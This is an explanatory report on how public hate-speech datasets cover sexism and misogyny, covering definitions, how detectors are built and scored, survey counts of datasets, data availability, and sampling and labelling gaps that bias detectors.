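# Misogyny in public hate-speech datasets: gaps in coverage and the case for sub-categories

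## What counts as misogynistic speech, and how is a detector judged?

Misogynistic speech attacks women because they are women. It ranges from threats of rape to insults about women's intelligence, and much of it now appears on social media. Nobody knows its scale precisely. *Divided by discipline?* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024), a review of research on online sexism, quotes a United Nations estimate that between 16 and 58 per cent of women have experienced digital abuse.

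Platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so companies and researchers have built programs that search for abuse. A classifier is a program that labels posts, and a detector is a classifier that identifies misogynistic ones. Detectors learn from a dataset, or corpus, of thousands of posts that people have read and labelled. The simplest labels are binary: misogynistic or not. Some researchers also record the kind of misogyny, such as a slur, a threat or a claim that women are stupid. Whether these sub-categories are worth the extra work depends on what people mean by misogyny and how well people and programs can recognise it.

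### Hate speech, sexism and misogyny

International human rights law has no agreed definition of hate speech. The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, defines it broadly as any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are, including their gender. The Council of Europe, in *Combating hate speech* (2022), includes expression that incites or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people, or that denigrates them, on grounds such as religion, sex or gender identity.

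Both definitions depend on the reason for the attack. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but does not refer to a group. It would not count as hate speech even if the target belongs to a group that often suffers abuse. Adding a slur for that group would make it hate speech, because the slur ties the threat to the target's membership. Similarly, calling a journalist a liar is an ordinary insult, but adding "like all women" makes it misogynistic.

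Sexism is broader than misogyny and does not require hatred. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2019)1* (2019) applies the word to acts, words and practices based on the idea that a person or group is inferior because of their sex, with the purpose or effect of, for example, humiliating people or reinforcing gender stereotypes. Since the effect is enough, a remark can be sexist even if the speaker meant no harm.

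In *Down Girl* (2018), the philosopher Kate Manne distinguished sexism from misogyny by their roles in a patriarchal society, one that favours men. Sexism is the ideology that justifies this order by making it look natural, for instance by holding that women are less rational than men, while misogyny enforces it by threatening, humiliating and punishing women who defy it. Manne told Cleary (2018), in *It Takes Many Kinds to Dismantle a Patriarchal Village*, that a sexist truly believes women are naturally worse at subjects such as maths, and might in theory learn otherwise. A misogynist typically wants to keep women out of such fields and is prepared to punish those who don't comply. On this account, misogyny doesn't require a hatred of women in general, since a man may like most women and still punish one who challenges him.

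Manne adds that sexism and misogyny usually occur together in the same person. In *Pornography and the Contrast Between Sexism and Misogyny*, McGlynn, a sympathetic critic, argues that Manne's book draws the contrast too sharply. McGlynn points out that mainstream pornography mostly counts as sexism under Manne's distinction, since it spreads an ideology about what women want, yet it is often violent and abusive. McGlynn keeps the distinction but warns against treating sexism as the milder of the two.

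Manne's distinction is hard to apply in software because whether a remark polices women depends on who said it, to whom, and what came before it. Khurana and colleagues note that researchers commonly have only the text. A definition based on the words is easier to use for sorting posts. Under this definition, misogyny is hostility or abuse directed at women, or at a closely related group such as feminists, because of their gender, and sexism consists of beliefs and statements that justify women's unequal standing.

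Abercrombie, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Resources for Automated Identification of Online Gender-Based Violence*, found that computational researchers often use "sexism" and "misogyny" loosely and interchangeably. Dutta and colleagues report the same habit, along with a continuing disagreement over definitions. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, chose the word "sexism" to include subtle prejudice as well as open hate. But they defined sexist content as any abuse, implicit or explicit, directed towards women based on their gender, which would serve equally well as a definition of misogyny. The labelling instructions are therefore a better guide to a dataset's contents than the word in its title.

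### Hostile and benevolent sexism

The psychologists Glick and Fiske (1996), in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, proposed that sexist attitudes have two components, a distinction that matters for detection because one of them can sound friendly. Hostile sexism is open antagonism towards women. Benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it but still casts women as weak or bound to a role.

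Their inventory is a questionnaire of 22 statements, which EMERGE's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)* page reproduces in full. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One hostile item is "Women are too easily offended," and one benevolent item is "Women should be cherished and protected by men." Across six studies with 2,250 respondents, Glick and Fiske found that people who agree more with the hostile statements also tend to agree more with the benevolent ones. In *Hostile and benevolent sexism*, Glick and Fiske (1997) argued that both forms help to justify and maintain patriarchy and traditional gender roles. Orly Bareket and Susan Fiske, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, give the everyday example of a boss who assigns a woman simpler or safer tasks and unintentionally holds her back.

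The statement about cherishing women contains no insult, so a program that searches for abusive words would miss it. It's also far from obvious that a detector should flag it. A moderator enforcing a hate speech rule would probably leave it up, and might also leave up "Women are too easily offended", although that is a hostile item. A researcher measuring sexism on a platform would want to detect both. Khurana and colleagues argue more generally that the right definition depends on the task, and that a platform trying to keep its users safe may reasonably use a broader one than a system that supports law enforcement.

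### Building a detector

Kirk and colleagues organised a competition in which research teams submitted rival detectors of sexism. It is a good example of how such detectors are built.

Collecting posts at random rarely works because abuse is rare. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that it could make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of what people post, and sexism is only part of that. A random sample of 20,000 posts might hold a few dozen useful examples, so researchers search where they expect to find abuse. The easiest method is keyword sampling, which collects posts containing chosen words and therefore favours explicit abuse. Kirk and colleagues instead combined six methods. They gathered tens of millions of comments from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and from 24 Reddit forums associated with hostility to women. They then drew 10,000 comments per site, some by keyword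 and others by the scores that existing abuse classifiers gave them. In the resulting dataset, 24% of comments were sexist, a far higher share than on an ordinary platform.

Annotators then label the posts under written guidelines that define each label and explain examples and borderline cases. Researchers can ask annotators to apply the guidelines strictly, or invite personal judgement to study how opinions differ. A team training a detector generally needs the strict approach, since the detector learns from any inconsistencies in the labels. Kirk and colleagues recruited 19 annotators, all of whom identified as women, and gave them a 200-comment screening test and further training. Three annotators labelled each comment, and when they disagreed on whether it was sexist, an expert decided.

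Kirk and colleagues put 70% of the labelled posts into a training set, 10% into a development set and 20% into a test set. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training adjusts those values until the model's answers for the posts in the training set come close to the annotators' labels. Builders use the development set to compare versions of the model as they work. They keep the test set back until the end, because a model trained on the test posts could score well by memorising them.

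Most modern detectors build on existing models. Kirk and colleagues took language models that had already learned general patterns of English from large amounts of text, and trained them further on the labelled comments. The newest large language models can label posts from written instructions alone, with no training set for the task, but testing how well they do it still requires labelled posts.

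### Scoring a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 80 are misogynistic. A detector flags 100 posts, and 40 of those flags are right.

| | Misogynistic | Not misogynistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the detector gets right, which here is (40 + 860) / 1,000 = 0.90. A program that never flags anything would get 920 posts right and score higher, at 0.92, even though it would find no misogynistic posts. In the competition's test set, which uses real data, a program that always answered "not sexist" would be right 76% of the time.

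Precision and recall avoid this problem by ignoring the 860 easy cases. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are misogynistic: 40 out of 100, or 0.40. Recall is the share of misogynistic posts that the detector finds: 40 out of 80, or 0.50. Low precision means moderators waste time on innocent posts, or the platform punishes innocent people. Low recall means abuse stays up. Builders can usually trade one for the other, because most classifiers score each post and the builder chooses the score at which a post is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but also raises more false alarms.

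F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.50) = 0.44. F1 uses the harmonic mean instead of the ordinary average because the harmonic mean stays low when either number is low. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.08, which gives an ordinary average of 0.54 but an F1 of 0.15.

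Researchers can also calculate F1 for the posts that are not misogynistic. The detector leaves 900 posts unflagged, and 860 of them are not misogynistic, a precision of 0.96. Those 860 are out of 920 non-misogynistic posts in total, so its recall is 0.93 and its F1 is 0.95. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, here (0.44 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.69, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 on misogynistic posts and 0.96 on the others, so its macro F1 is 0.48, well below the detector's.

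Kirk and colleagues chose macro F1 for their competition because the classes were unequal in size, and the best of their own baseline models scored 0.82 on the yes-or-no question. Macro F1 can be fairly high even when performance on the class of interest is poor. In the invented case, it is 0.69 although F1 on the posts that matter is only 0.44. Macro F1 is also unstable when there are many small classes. If a test set has only 20 posts of some kind, each one that the model finds or misses changes recall for that class by 0.05.

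Scores also depend on how common misogyny is in the test set. Suppose the same detector is run on 1,000 posts from a live platform, of which only 10 are misogynistic. If it still finds half of those 10 and wrongly flags 60 out of every 920 non-misogynistic posts, it will raise 5 correct flags and about 65 false ones. Precision falls from 0.40 to about 0.07, although the detector hasn't changed.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

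All of these measures treat the annotators' labels as correct, so it matters whether annotators label the same post consistently. They don't always do so. Khurana and colleagues describe a widely used dataset in which retweets of the same message have different labels.

A simple way to check labels is to give two people the same posts and count how often they agree. Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 posts. They both label the same 5 posts misogynistic and the same 85 not misogynistic. Each also labels 5 posts misogynistic that the other does not. They agree on 90 posts, so raw agreement is 90%.

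Most of that agreement would have happened by chance. Each annotator says yes to 10 posts in 100. If both assigned their yeses at random, they would both say yes to 1% of posts (0.10 × 0.10) and both say no to 81% (0.90 × 0.90), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa divides the annotators' agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. The annotators exceeded chance by 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08, and perfect agreement would have exceeded it by 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Versions of the measure exist for three or more annotators and for more than two labels.

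A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, since two people with the same blind spot will agree with each other. Kappa also falls quickly when a label is rare. If two annotators each say yes to half of 100 posts and disagree on 10, they agree on 90% of the posts and kappa is 0.80. If each uses a label on only two of the 100 posts, and they coincide on one, they agree on 98% of the posts but kappa is 0.49.

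## How many public hate-speech datasets cover sexism or misogyny?

The answer ranges from 13 to 172, depending on what one counts. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets for detecting hateful communication, published in 341 papers up to March 2022. Sexism was the subject of 13 (3%). Dataset creators named gender as a possible target of hate in 172 (35%), second only to race, at 188 (38%).

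The 13 dedicated datasets have sexism as their main subject. Most of the 172 are general collections whose creators listed gender alongside other targets, such as race, religion (158 datasets) and sexuality (110). Another 178 datasets have no stated target.

To get these numbers, Yu and colleagues searched three academic databases with combinations of words for the topic (such as "hate" or "troll"), the type of content, the dataset and its online source, and found 2,533 papers. They discarded those that did not introduce a suitable dataset, and three annotators read the rest in full and recorded each dataset's subject and targets. The true total is probably higher than 492, because they considered only publications in English and dropped papers whose abstracts did not mention a new dataset.

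### Naming gender, labelling it and finding it

Many of the 172 datasets probably contain few posts marked as attacks on women. Yu and colleagues distinguish three ways a group can be a target in a dataset. A conceptualized target appears in the creators' definition of hate. An operationalized target is one the creators took concrete steps to capture, for instance by searching for posts about that group or giving annotators a label for it. A detected target appears in the posts, whether or not anyone planned for it.

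A team might define hate speech as attacks on people's race, gender or religion, but give its annotators a label only for attacks on women. Race, gender and religion are then all conceptualized targets, but only gender is operationalized. If some of the posts the team collects attack people for their politics, politics is a detected target that the team never intended to include.

In their large count, Yu and colleagues merged conceptualized and operationalized targets because the papers often made the two hard to tell apart. A dataset therefore belongs to the 172 even if gender appears only in its definition. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 71 took their definition from earlier work and another 23 reported none. Widely used definitions of hate speech, such as the United Nations one, already mention gender, so a team that borrows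 one names gender even if it does nothing else to cover it.

Yu and colleagues looked closely at 15 widely cited English datasets. Ten had definitions that named targets, but the creators of only three of those ten also used the targets when collecting or labelling posts. In the other seven, the annotators often read about the targeted groups in their instructions but recorded only whether a post was hateful. Yu and colleagues suspect that cost is one reason, since labelling targets takes extra time. Another is that many competitions ask only whether a post is hateful.

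The 15 datasets were a convenience sample, so they can't establish the proportion for all 492. But if roughly seven in ten holds for the larger group, researchers can't pull out the posts about women from most of the 172 without labelling them again. The lack of labels also affects what is in the data. In the sample of 15, targets that creators had both defined and labelled made up a larger share of the hateful posts, while targets that appeared only in the definition were often scarce or missing.

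Yu and colleagues used a word list to find the detected targets. They started with 51 terms that earlier researchers had selected from Hatebase, a large public collection of hate-speech vocabulary, and added words until the list covered 11 categories, such as gender, race and age. If a hateful post contained a listed word, they counted the matching group as a target. A single category that a dataset's creators had neither defined nor labelled accounted for 1% to 16% of the posts with a match, depending on the dataset.

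For example, Yu and colleagues say that if many posts in a dataset on hatred of women also attack left-wing politics, a detector trained on it may learn to flag opposition to the left. A platform using that detector would then remove political opinions.

The word list often misidentifies targets, though. To check it, the team read 33 posts, three for each category, and found that the list had identified the correct target in 21. They report an average precision of 68% across the categories. With about a third of the matches wrong, some of the unplanned targets must be errors, and a category at 1% or 2% could consist entirely of errors. The list did better on the targets that creators label most often and worse on age and body image, so its matches for gender were probably more reliable than average, but the team checked only three posts for gender.

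Yu and colleagues did not measure the list's recall, but one of their results gives a rough idea of it. The small dataset by Jha and Mamidi (2017), one of the 15, contains only sexist tweets, sorted into hostile and benevolent. The word list found a gender term in about 60% of these tweets and no target of any kind in 36%. So it seems to have missed gender in roughly four of every ten, as one would expect when some of the sexism is benevolent and free of insults.

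Even a dataset with proper gender labels may not isolate the abuse of women. Yu and colleagues did not divide gender into sub-categories. Abercrombie and colleagues listed how each dataset's creators defined gendered abuse. One dataset in their review has separate labels for female, male, transgender and non-binary people, while another treats gender and sexual orientation as a single target.

These counts also miss some abuse of women. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, point out that female politicians may receive more personal abuse than other politicians without any reference to their being women. Their gender may have motivated the abuse, but a dataset of personal attacks would not record that.

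### Dedicated datasets

On 21 April 2023, Abercrombie and colleagues searched for resources on gendered abuse in DBLP, an index of computer science papers, and in the *Hate Speech Dataset Catalogue*, a public list that Derczynski, Vidgen and colleagues maintain. They searched for words beginning with "misogyn" or "sexis" and for "gender based violence", and they went through the catalogue by hand for general datasets with a category for such abuse. They kept 63 resources. The stated target is sexism in 28 of them and misogyny in 16, and the other 19 include gendered abuse as one category or target in a wider scheme.

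The sexism and misogyny groups total 44 datasets, more than three times the 13 that Yu and colleagues found. The later search date explains only part of the gap, since roughly thirty of the 44 date from 2021 or earlier. A bigger reason is that Abercrombie and colleagues sorted resources by the word their creators used for gendered abuse, and a dataset can have a "sexism" label without being about sexism. For example, Talat and Hovy (2016) labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Gomez and colleagues (2020) labelled almost 150,000 tweets containing images for attacks on several communities, and "sexist" was one of the labels. At least five of the 44 are general datasets like these, so fewer than 40 are dedicated to sexism or misogyny.

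The list also treats successive releases as separate resources. Three of the entries are the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions of EXIST, a yearly competition in detecting sexism, and three more are French datasets from a single research group. This is reasonable for a list meant to help people download data, but it means there are fewer independent efforts to study sexism than entries.

Of the two figures for dedicated datasets, 13 and something under 40, the first is probably too low, because a search for "sexis" and "misogyn" finds papers that a search for hate speech in general misses. But the choice makes little difference to the proportion. Even if all of the roughly thirty resources from 2021 or earlier were dedicated and belonged among the 492, they would make up only 6% of the total.

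Narrower surveys show the same thing. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 datasets with English text that can be used to train a program to give one post several labels at once, such as racist and sexist. Eight of them address misogyny. Two of these also label racism, one covers hatred of immigrants as well as women, and one is mainly about aggression, with an extra yes-or-no question on misogyny. The other four are only about sexism or misogyny. The list is incomplete, since it omits the 20,000 comments that Kirk and colleagues labelled for sexism and its sub-categories.

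The other large surveys are less helpful. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 public datasets of abusive language and cite five sources as examples of data that include sexism, but they don't say how many of the 63 do. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Resources and benchmark corpora for hate speech detection*, covered 64 datasets. According to Yu and colleagues, they sorted these by topic, with misogyny as one possible topic, and not by the group under attack. Wang and colleagues, who ran the most recent of these searches, compared datasets by definition, purpose, language, source and labelling method. They left "sexism" and "racism" out of their search terms to avoid favouring particular kinds of hate, so we can't tell from their total of 135 whether dedicated datasets have become more common.

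| Survey | Search | What the researchers looked for | Datasets | Count for sexism, misogyny or gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and Derczynski | February 2019 to February 2020 | Public datasets of online abuse | 63 | None given |
| Yu and colleagues | Papers up to March 2022 | Datasets of hateful communication | 492 | 13 on sexism; 172 with gender as a target |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 21 April 2023 | Datasets with labels for gendered abuse | 63 | 28 sexism, 16 misogyny, 19 as one category |
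| Bäumler and colleagues | April to May 2024 | Datasets with English text for multi-label training | 28 | 8 on misogyny, 4 of them on nothing else |
| Wang and colleagues | January to February 2025 | Datasets of hateful or offensive text | 135 | None given |

The totals cannot be added together because the surveys include some of the same datasets. For example, Abercrombie and Bäumler both list Talat and Hovy's tweets.

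### How many can researchers still obtain?

Yu and colleagues found that the creators of 251 of the 492 datasets (51%) either gave a link or offered to share the data on request. The links for 21 of these were wrong or dead, which left 230, or 47% of the total.

Abercrombie and colleagues report much better availability than Yu and colleagues. Of their 63 resources, 55 were available, although two of those required a sign-up or an email. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two groups found datasets. One of Abercrombie and colleagues' two sources was the catalogue by Derczynski and colleagues, which lists only datasets that people can download. Yu and colleagues started from papers, so they also counted datasets that nobody had released.

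Datasets described as available may also be impossible to retrieve in full if they come from Twitter, now X, which supplies about half of the resources on gendered abuse. Because of licensing and privacy rules, most creators of Twitter datasets share only each tweet's ID number and label. Other researchers must fetch the text from the platform, and they can't if the author or the platform has deleted the tweet. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset, a collection of replies to hate speech, lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months. They also report that Talat and Hovy's tweets, among the most widely used data in the field, had degraded considerably. Abercrombie and colleagues expected later changes to the platform's access rules to make retrieval even harder.

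Vidgen and Derczynski note that abusive posts disappear at a higher rate than harmless ones, and that the most overt abuse is likely to go first. Suppose a dataset starts with 3,000 misogynistic tweets and 7,000 others, and that 60% of the misogynistic ones and 30% of the others vanish. That leaves 1,200 misogynistic tweets and 4,900 others, so the misogynistic share falls from 30% to about 20%. Two teams that download the same dataset a year apart may train and test on noticeably different data, and their scores would then not be comparable.

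Competition data are usually more stable, but the organisers tend to require registration. Bäumler and colleagues could download 16 of their 28 datasets freely. Eight required registration or an application, three had apparently never been released, and one had gone offline. None of the four datasets that deal only with sexism or misogyny could be downloaded directly. Three required a login, and the link to the fourth, about 13,000 entries from a website where people report the sexism they have experienced, no longer worked. Bäumler and colleagues did not test whether registering still gave access to the data, so the three that required a login may well be obtainable.

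### Datasets released since 2023

The two public lists that might keep the count current depend on volunteers to add datasets. Vidgen and Derczynski launched their catalogue with the 63 datasets in their review, and contributors have to submit each new one individually. Wang and colleagues counted 124 papers in 25 languages in the catalogue by early 2025, but found its coverage thin after 2023. Abercrombie and colleagues put their list in a public repository, GBV-Resources, and also invited additions.

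New dedicated datasets have still kept appearing. EXIST has continued every year. According to *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025), a paper by a competing team, the 2025 edition includes 10,034 Twitter posts. The organisers labelled each post as sexist or not and assigned the sexist ones to one or more of five categories. The competing team also trained on data from all four earlier editions. Sheppard and colleagues released another misogyny dataset in 2024. *BiaSWE* (2025) describes what its creators believe to be the first resource for detecting misogyny in Swedish.

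Some datasets also cover images and video. Work on sexism in images usually uses memes, and Fersini and colleagues released 15,000 of them in 2022 for a competition on misogyny. *MuSeD* (2025) introduces a Spanish dataset of social media videos and describes video as a new field for sexism detection, since earlier video datasets were mostly about hate speech in general.

*GENDIS* (2026) may not belong in the count. It covers gender-related discourse and stance in YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, a broader subject than misogyny. A strict count of dedicated datasets might exclude it, though it would be useful for studying how people in those countries talk about women.

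With these additions, a generous estimate for late 2026 is around forty dedicated datasets, or somewhat more if every yearly edition of EXIST counts separately. That is few compared with the nearly 500 hate-speech datasets that existed in early 2022. Datasets that mention gender are more common, and made up more than a third of that total. Dedicated datasets are more useful for studying sub-categories. According to *BiaSWE*, most of them already divide misogyny into types, whereas general datasets often have no gender label.

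## What do the existing datasets leave out, and what do detectors miss as a result?

Most of the forty or so dedicated datasets hold written posts, usually from Twitter and often in English, that researchers found by keyword search. These datasets contain plenty of open abuse but much less misogyny expressed politely, in slang, in pictures or in other languages. Detectors trained on them make recognisable mistakes. Researchers have traced some of these mistakes to the data, but for others the link is only a plausible guess.

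### Platforms, languages and dates

Twitter is by far the largest source. Abercrombie and colleagues put its share at 51.8%, apparently of all the platforms they recorded, since many datasets draw on several. The share is higher when counted by resource, as more than 40 of the 63 they list contain tweets. Wang and colleagues found a similar concentration in hate-speech datasets generally. Of their 135 datasets, 70 use Twitter data, 15 use Facebook and two use Instagram.

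Researchers have relied on Twitter largely because it long made posts easy to download and had lenient rules for sharing them. Abercrombie and colleagues found no evidence that researchers had chosen platforms to suit the needs of victims or the organisations that support them. A collection of short, public tweets will hold few examples of other online abuse of women, such as threatening private messages, deepfakes, sexual images shared without consent and the release of private details.

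The 63 resources cover 16 languages. Twenty-six are only in English, and all nine multilingual ones include it, so 35 contain some English. Spanish and Arabic follow with eight each. Abercrombie and colleagues count one Chinese dataset, of Sina Weibo posts, although their list also includes a Taiwanese one in which sex is one of several categories.

It isn't clear whether English is becoming less dominant. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages and found that the English share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Wang and colleagues, who searched differently and covered 36 languages, found that the English share had stayed about the same.

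Even the English data come from only part of the English-speaking world. Tonneau and colleagues used location tags and user profiles to infer where Twitter users lived, and found that the United States and the United Kingdom supplied far more of the English tweets than their share of English speakers would predict. This picture is rough, because they could place only 8% of the posts in the English datasets. The imbalance matters because words change meaning between countries. They give the example of an abbreviation that is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. *GENDIS*, with its comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, fills part of this gap.

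Translating existing data is cheaper than collecting new data, but the results are mixed. According to Dutta and colleagues, one team improved its detectors by translating Spanish and English posts back and forth to create extra examples. Another translated misogynistic English tweets into Danish and found them a poor substitute for Danish posts.

Datasets also become outdated. Abercrombie and colleagues found that 25 of the 63 datasets don't report when the posts were written, and that all but one were collected once and never updated. The exception grew over time as people worked with a model to produce new examples. If a detector is trained on tweets from 2018, its training data won't include an insult that became popular in 2022. A test set from 2018 won't include it either, so testing won't reveal the problem.

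### How keyword sampling shapes a dataset

Keyword sampling is the most common way of choosing posts. Wang and colleagues counted 73 datasets that used it, and Abercrombie and colleagues found only one resource on gendered abuse that relied on random selection. With keyword sampling, annotators never see posts that contain none of the keywords.

Suppose a platform carries 1,000 misogynistic posts in a week, and 400 contain a word on the keyword list used to collect the dataset. The other 600 can't enter the dataset, however many posts the team labels. The test set comes from the same collection, so a detector could miss all 600 and still score well on it.

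Existing datasets often leave out benevolent sexism. A team could catch more of it by searching for "women", but would then have to read many harmless posts.

Coded slang, by contrast, is missing because a team can't search for a term it doesn't know. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, note that people have used ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" as code for hateful meanings. They also cite a study in which rare or unknown words appeared in 43% of the abusive tweets that detectors missed. That figure would be more informative alongside the percentage for tweets that detectors caught.

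Some remarks are abusive only in context. "You should smile more" is ordinary advice from a photographer, but it's a put-down in reply to a politician's speech. A keyword search can't distinguish the two uses. Even if the remark entered a dataset, annotators would usually see it alone, because nearly all the resources in Abercrombie and colleagues' list consist of separate posts or comments.

Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to find hateful tweets that keyword searches miss. They trained several classifiers on five older datasets and used them to score a large random sample of tweets. They then paid people to label a random selection of the tweets that at least one classifier had scored as likely to be hateful. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets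 that contained a word from a standard list of hate words, they found about 15 that did not. The proportion without such a word may be much higher on Twitter as a whole, because classifiers trained on keyword data selected the tweets for labelling.

They then trained three detectors on 80% of these tweets and tested them on the rest. The best was based on BERT, a Google language model that many researchers adapted for this task at the time.

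| Test tweets | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a listed hate word | 65 of 119 | 88 of 518 |
| Without one | 4 of 15 | 11 of 294 |

The detector relied on the listed words, so it was more likely to flag a tweet containing one, whether or not the tweet was hateful. But 15 tweets are too few for a firm estimate, and the data covered hate against any group, not only women.

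Searching by author or by forum avoids relying on a word list but introduces other distortions. Rahman and colleagues report that a single user wrote 44% of the sexist tweets in Talat and Hovy's dataset. A detector trained on it may learn that user's habits and favourite topics.

### Definitions that don't match

Even when a dataset includes a misogynistic post, the label may not show what kind of misogyny it contains. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2012 to 2022 that used computers to measure sexism or misogyny online. They found that social scientists describe sexism as a set of attitudes, some of them friendly in tone, while computer scientists mostly reduce it to a yes-or-no question about a text. Thirty-two of the 48 studies used binary labels.

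Neosexism is an example of what datasets can leave out. Tougas and colleagues introduced the term in 1995 to describe a conflict between egalitarian values and leftover negative feelings towards women. A neosexist might support equality in principle but complain that women now get special treatment. Dutta and colleagues report that a Danish team that included neosexism among its categories found it to be the most common form of misogyny in its data and the one that caused most of the disagreement between annotators. If that team had defined misogyny as hatred of women, it would probably have labelled many of these posts harmless.

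Abercrombie and colleagues found that most datasets on "sexism" define the term only superficially, for instance as "hate against women". Samory and colleagues (2021) instead based their written labeling instructions on nearly 30 psychological scales and used them to relabel older datasets. Dutta and colleagues report that only about 60% of the posts originally labeled sexist still qualified.

Definitions also conflict over particular sentences. AMI EVALITA 2020, a competition on detecting misogyny in Italian tweets, labelled the sentence "women should be protected" as not misogynistic in its test material. The definition in *BiaSWE*, the Swedish dataset, counts the "need" to protect women as a possible form of misogyny. The sentence also closely resembles one of Glick and Fiske's items for benevolent sexism. A detector that follows one of these definitions will make errors when tested against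 the other.

Many studies rely on the definitions used in a few datasets. Half of the 48 studies in Dutta and colleagues' review used labels produced by other teams, and 14 used Talat and Hovy's tweet dataset or a follow-up set by Talat.

### Forms of abuse with little data

Datasets rarely treat backlash against feminism as its own category. This backlash includes claims that discrimination no longer exists and attempts to turn discussions of abuse back to men's concerns. Dutta and colleagues describe a 2018 competition dataset in which "derailing", the category for this second tactic, made up less than 2% of the examples, which gives a classifier little to learn from.

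Only one of the 63 datasets is dedicated to misogynoir, the combination of misogyny and anti-Black racism directed at Black women. It contains 4,532 tweets. General datasets don't necessarily make up for this. Wang and colleagues found 24 that require annotators to choose a single label from several. If "racist" and "sexist" are separate options, an annotator can record only one of them, even when the abuse is both.

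None of the 63 resources focuses mainly on abuse of trans women. One general dataset has a separate target label for trans women, and another puts all gender minorities under one label. Researchers who want to study this abuse therefore have to extract it from datasets designed for other purposes, if the labels allow it.

Until recently, almost no datasets included images or video. Of the 63 datasets, only Fersini and colleagues' memes and Gomez and colleagues' tweets include images. A meme can pair a harmless caption with a degrading photograph, so a detector that reads only the caption will miss the abuse. Video datasets such as *MuSeD* are newer still.

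BiaSWE shows how much work it takes to fill a single gap. It collected 450 posts from Flashback, a large Swedish forum that protects users' anonymity. It started with a Danish keyword list, which was translated into Swedish and corrected by seven experts from research and civil society. The final list had 118 terms, including the Swedish word for "woman". Two to four experts read each post and decided whether it contained hate speech, whether it was misogynistic, which of five categories it belonged to, and how severe it was on a scale from 1 to 10. One category is anti-feminism, so the dataset also covers some backlash.

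At least one expert labelled 243 of BiaSWE's 450 posts misogynistic, but only 139 got that label from every expert who read them. That is a wide gap for a team that had written the definition together and held a workshop on its disagreements. The paper acknowledges that keyword selection favours explicit misogyny and that the experts struggled to judge posts out of context. So BiaSWE adds a language but keeps the sampling bias of earlier datasets. It is also too small to train a detector on its own, though it could test one.

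### Detectors that react to harmless words

If most training posts that mention women are abusive, a detector can learn to treat the word "woman" as a sign of abuse. For example, *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), a thesis, reports that detectors trained on sexist tweets were likely to label "You are a good woman" as sexist. This error affects people who talk about women for ordinary reasons, including women describing abuse they have received.

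*Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini, 2019) measures the problem with an artificial test set, built by filling sentence templates with different words for women so that each word appears in both misogynistic and harmless sentences. The Italian competition used the same idea, with examples such as "we appreciate women" and "we beat women", and the same sentences about "girls". A detector that responds only to the word for women can't distinguish "we appreciate women" from "we beat women". Nozza and colleagues also made their own detector less sensitive to these words, and their measures of bias improved.

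Training a detector to treat sentences like the Italian one about protecting women as harmless will reduce false alarms, but it will also make the detector miss some benevolent sexism. Short artificial sentences lack the context needed to tell a kind wish from a patronising rule.

The choice of training examples can make the bias worse. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) examines detectors trained on sexist posts that had been made harmless by changing a few words, a method meant to teach the model exactly what makes a post sexist. These detectors raised more false alarms on harmless uses of gendered words than detectors trained on the original posts. Using a more varied mix of edits reduced the problem.

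### Detectors that overlook hatred of women

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests whether detectors treat hatred of women like hatred of other groups. It contains 3,728 short sentences in 29 sets, each of which checks one ability, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a denial of hate. Many of the sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in for seven groups of people, so each group has the same 421 sentences except for its name. Five trained annotators checked every sentence and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.93).

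Röttger and colleagues ran the test on two commercial products and two versions of BERT, which they had trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the share of template sentences that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Women | The other six groups |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on tweets from Davidson and colleagues | 34.9% | 69.1% to 73.9% |
| BERT, trained on tweets from Founta and colleagues | 52.3% | 37.1% to 74.3% |
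| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 80.5% | 79.6% to 80.8% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 23.0% | 23.0% to 27.6% |

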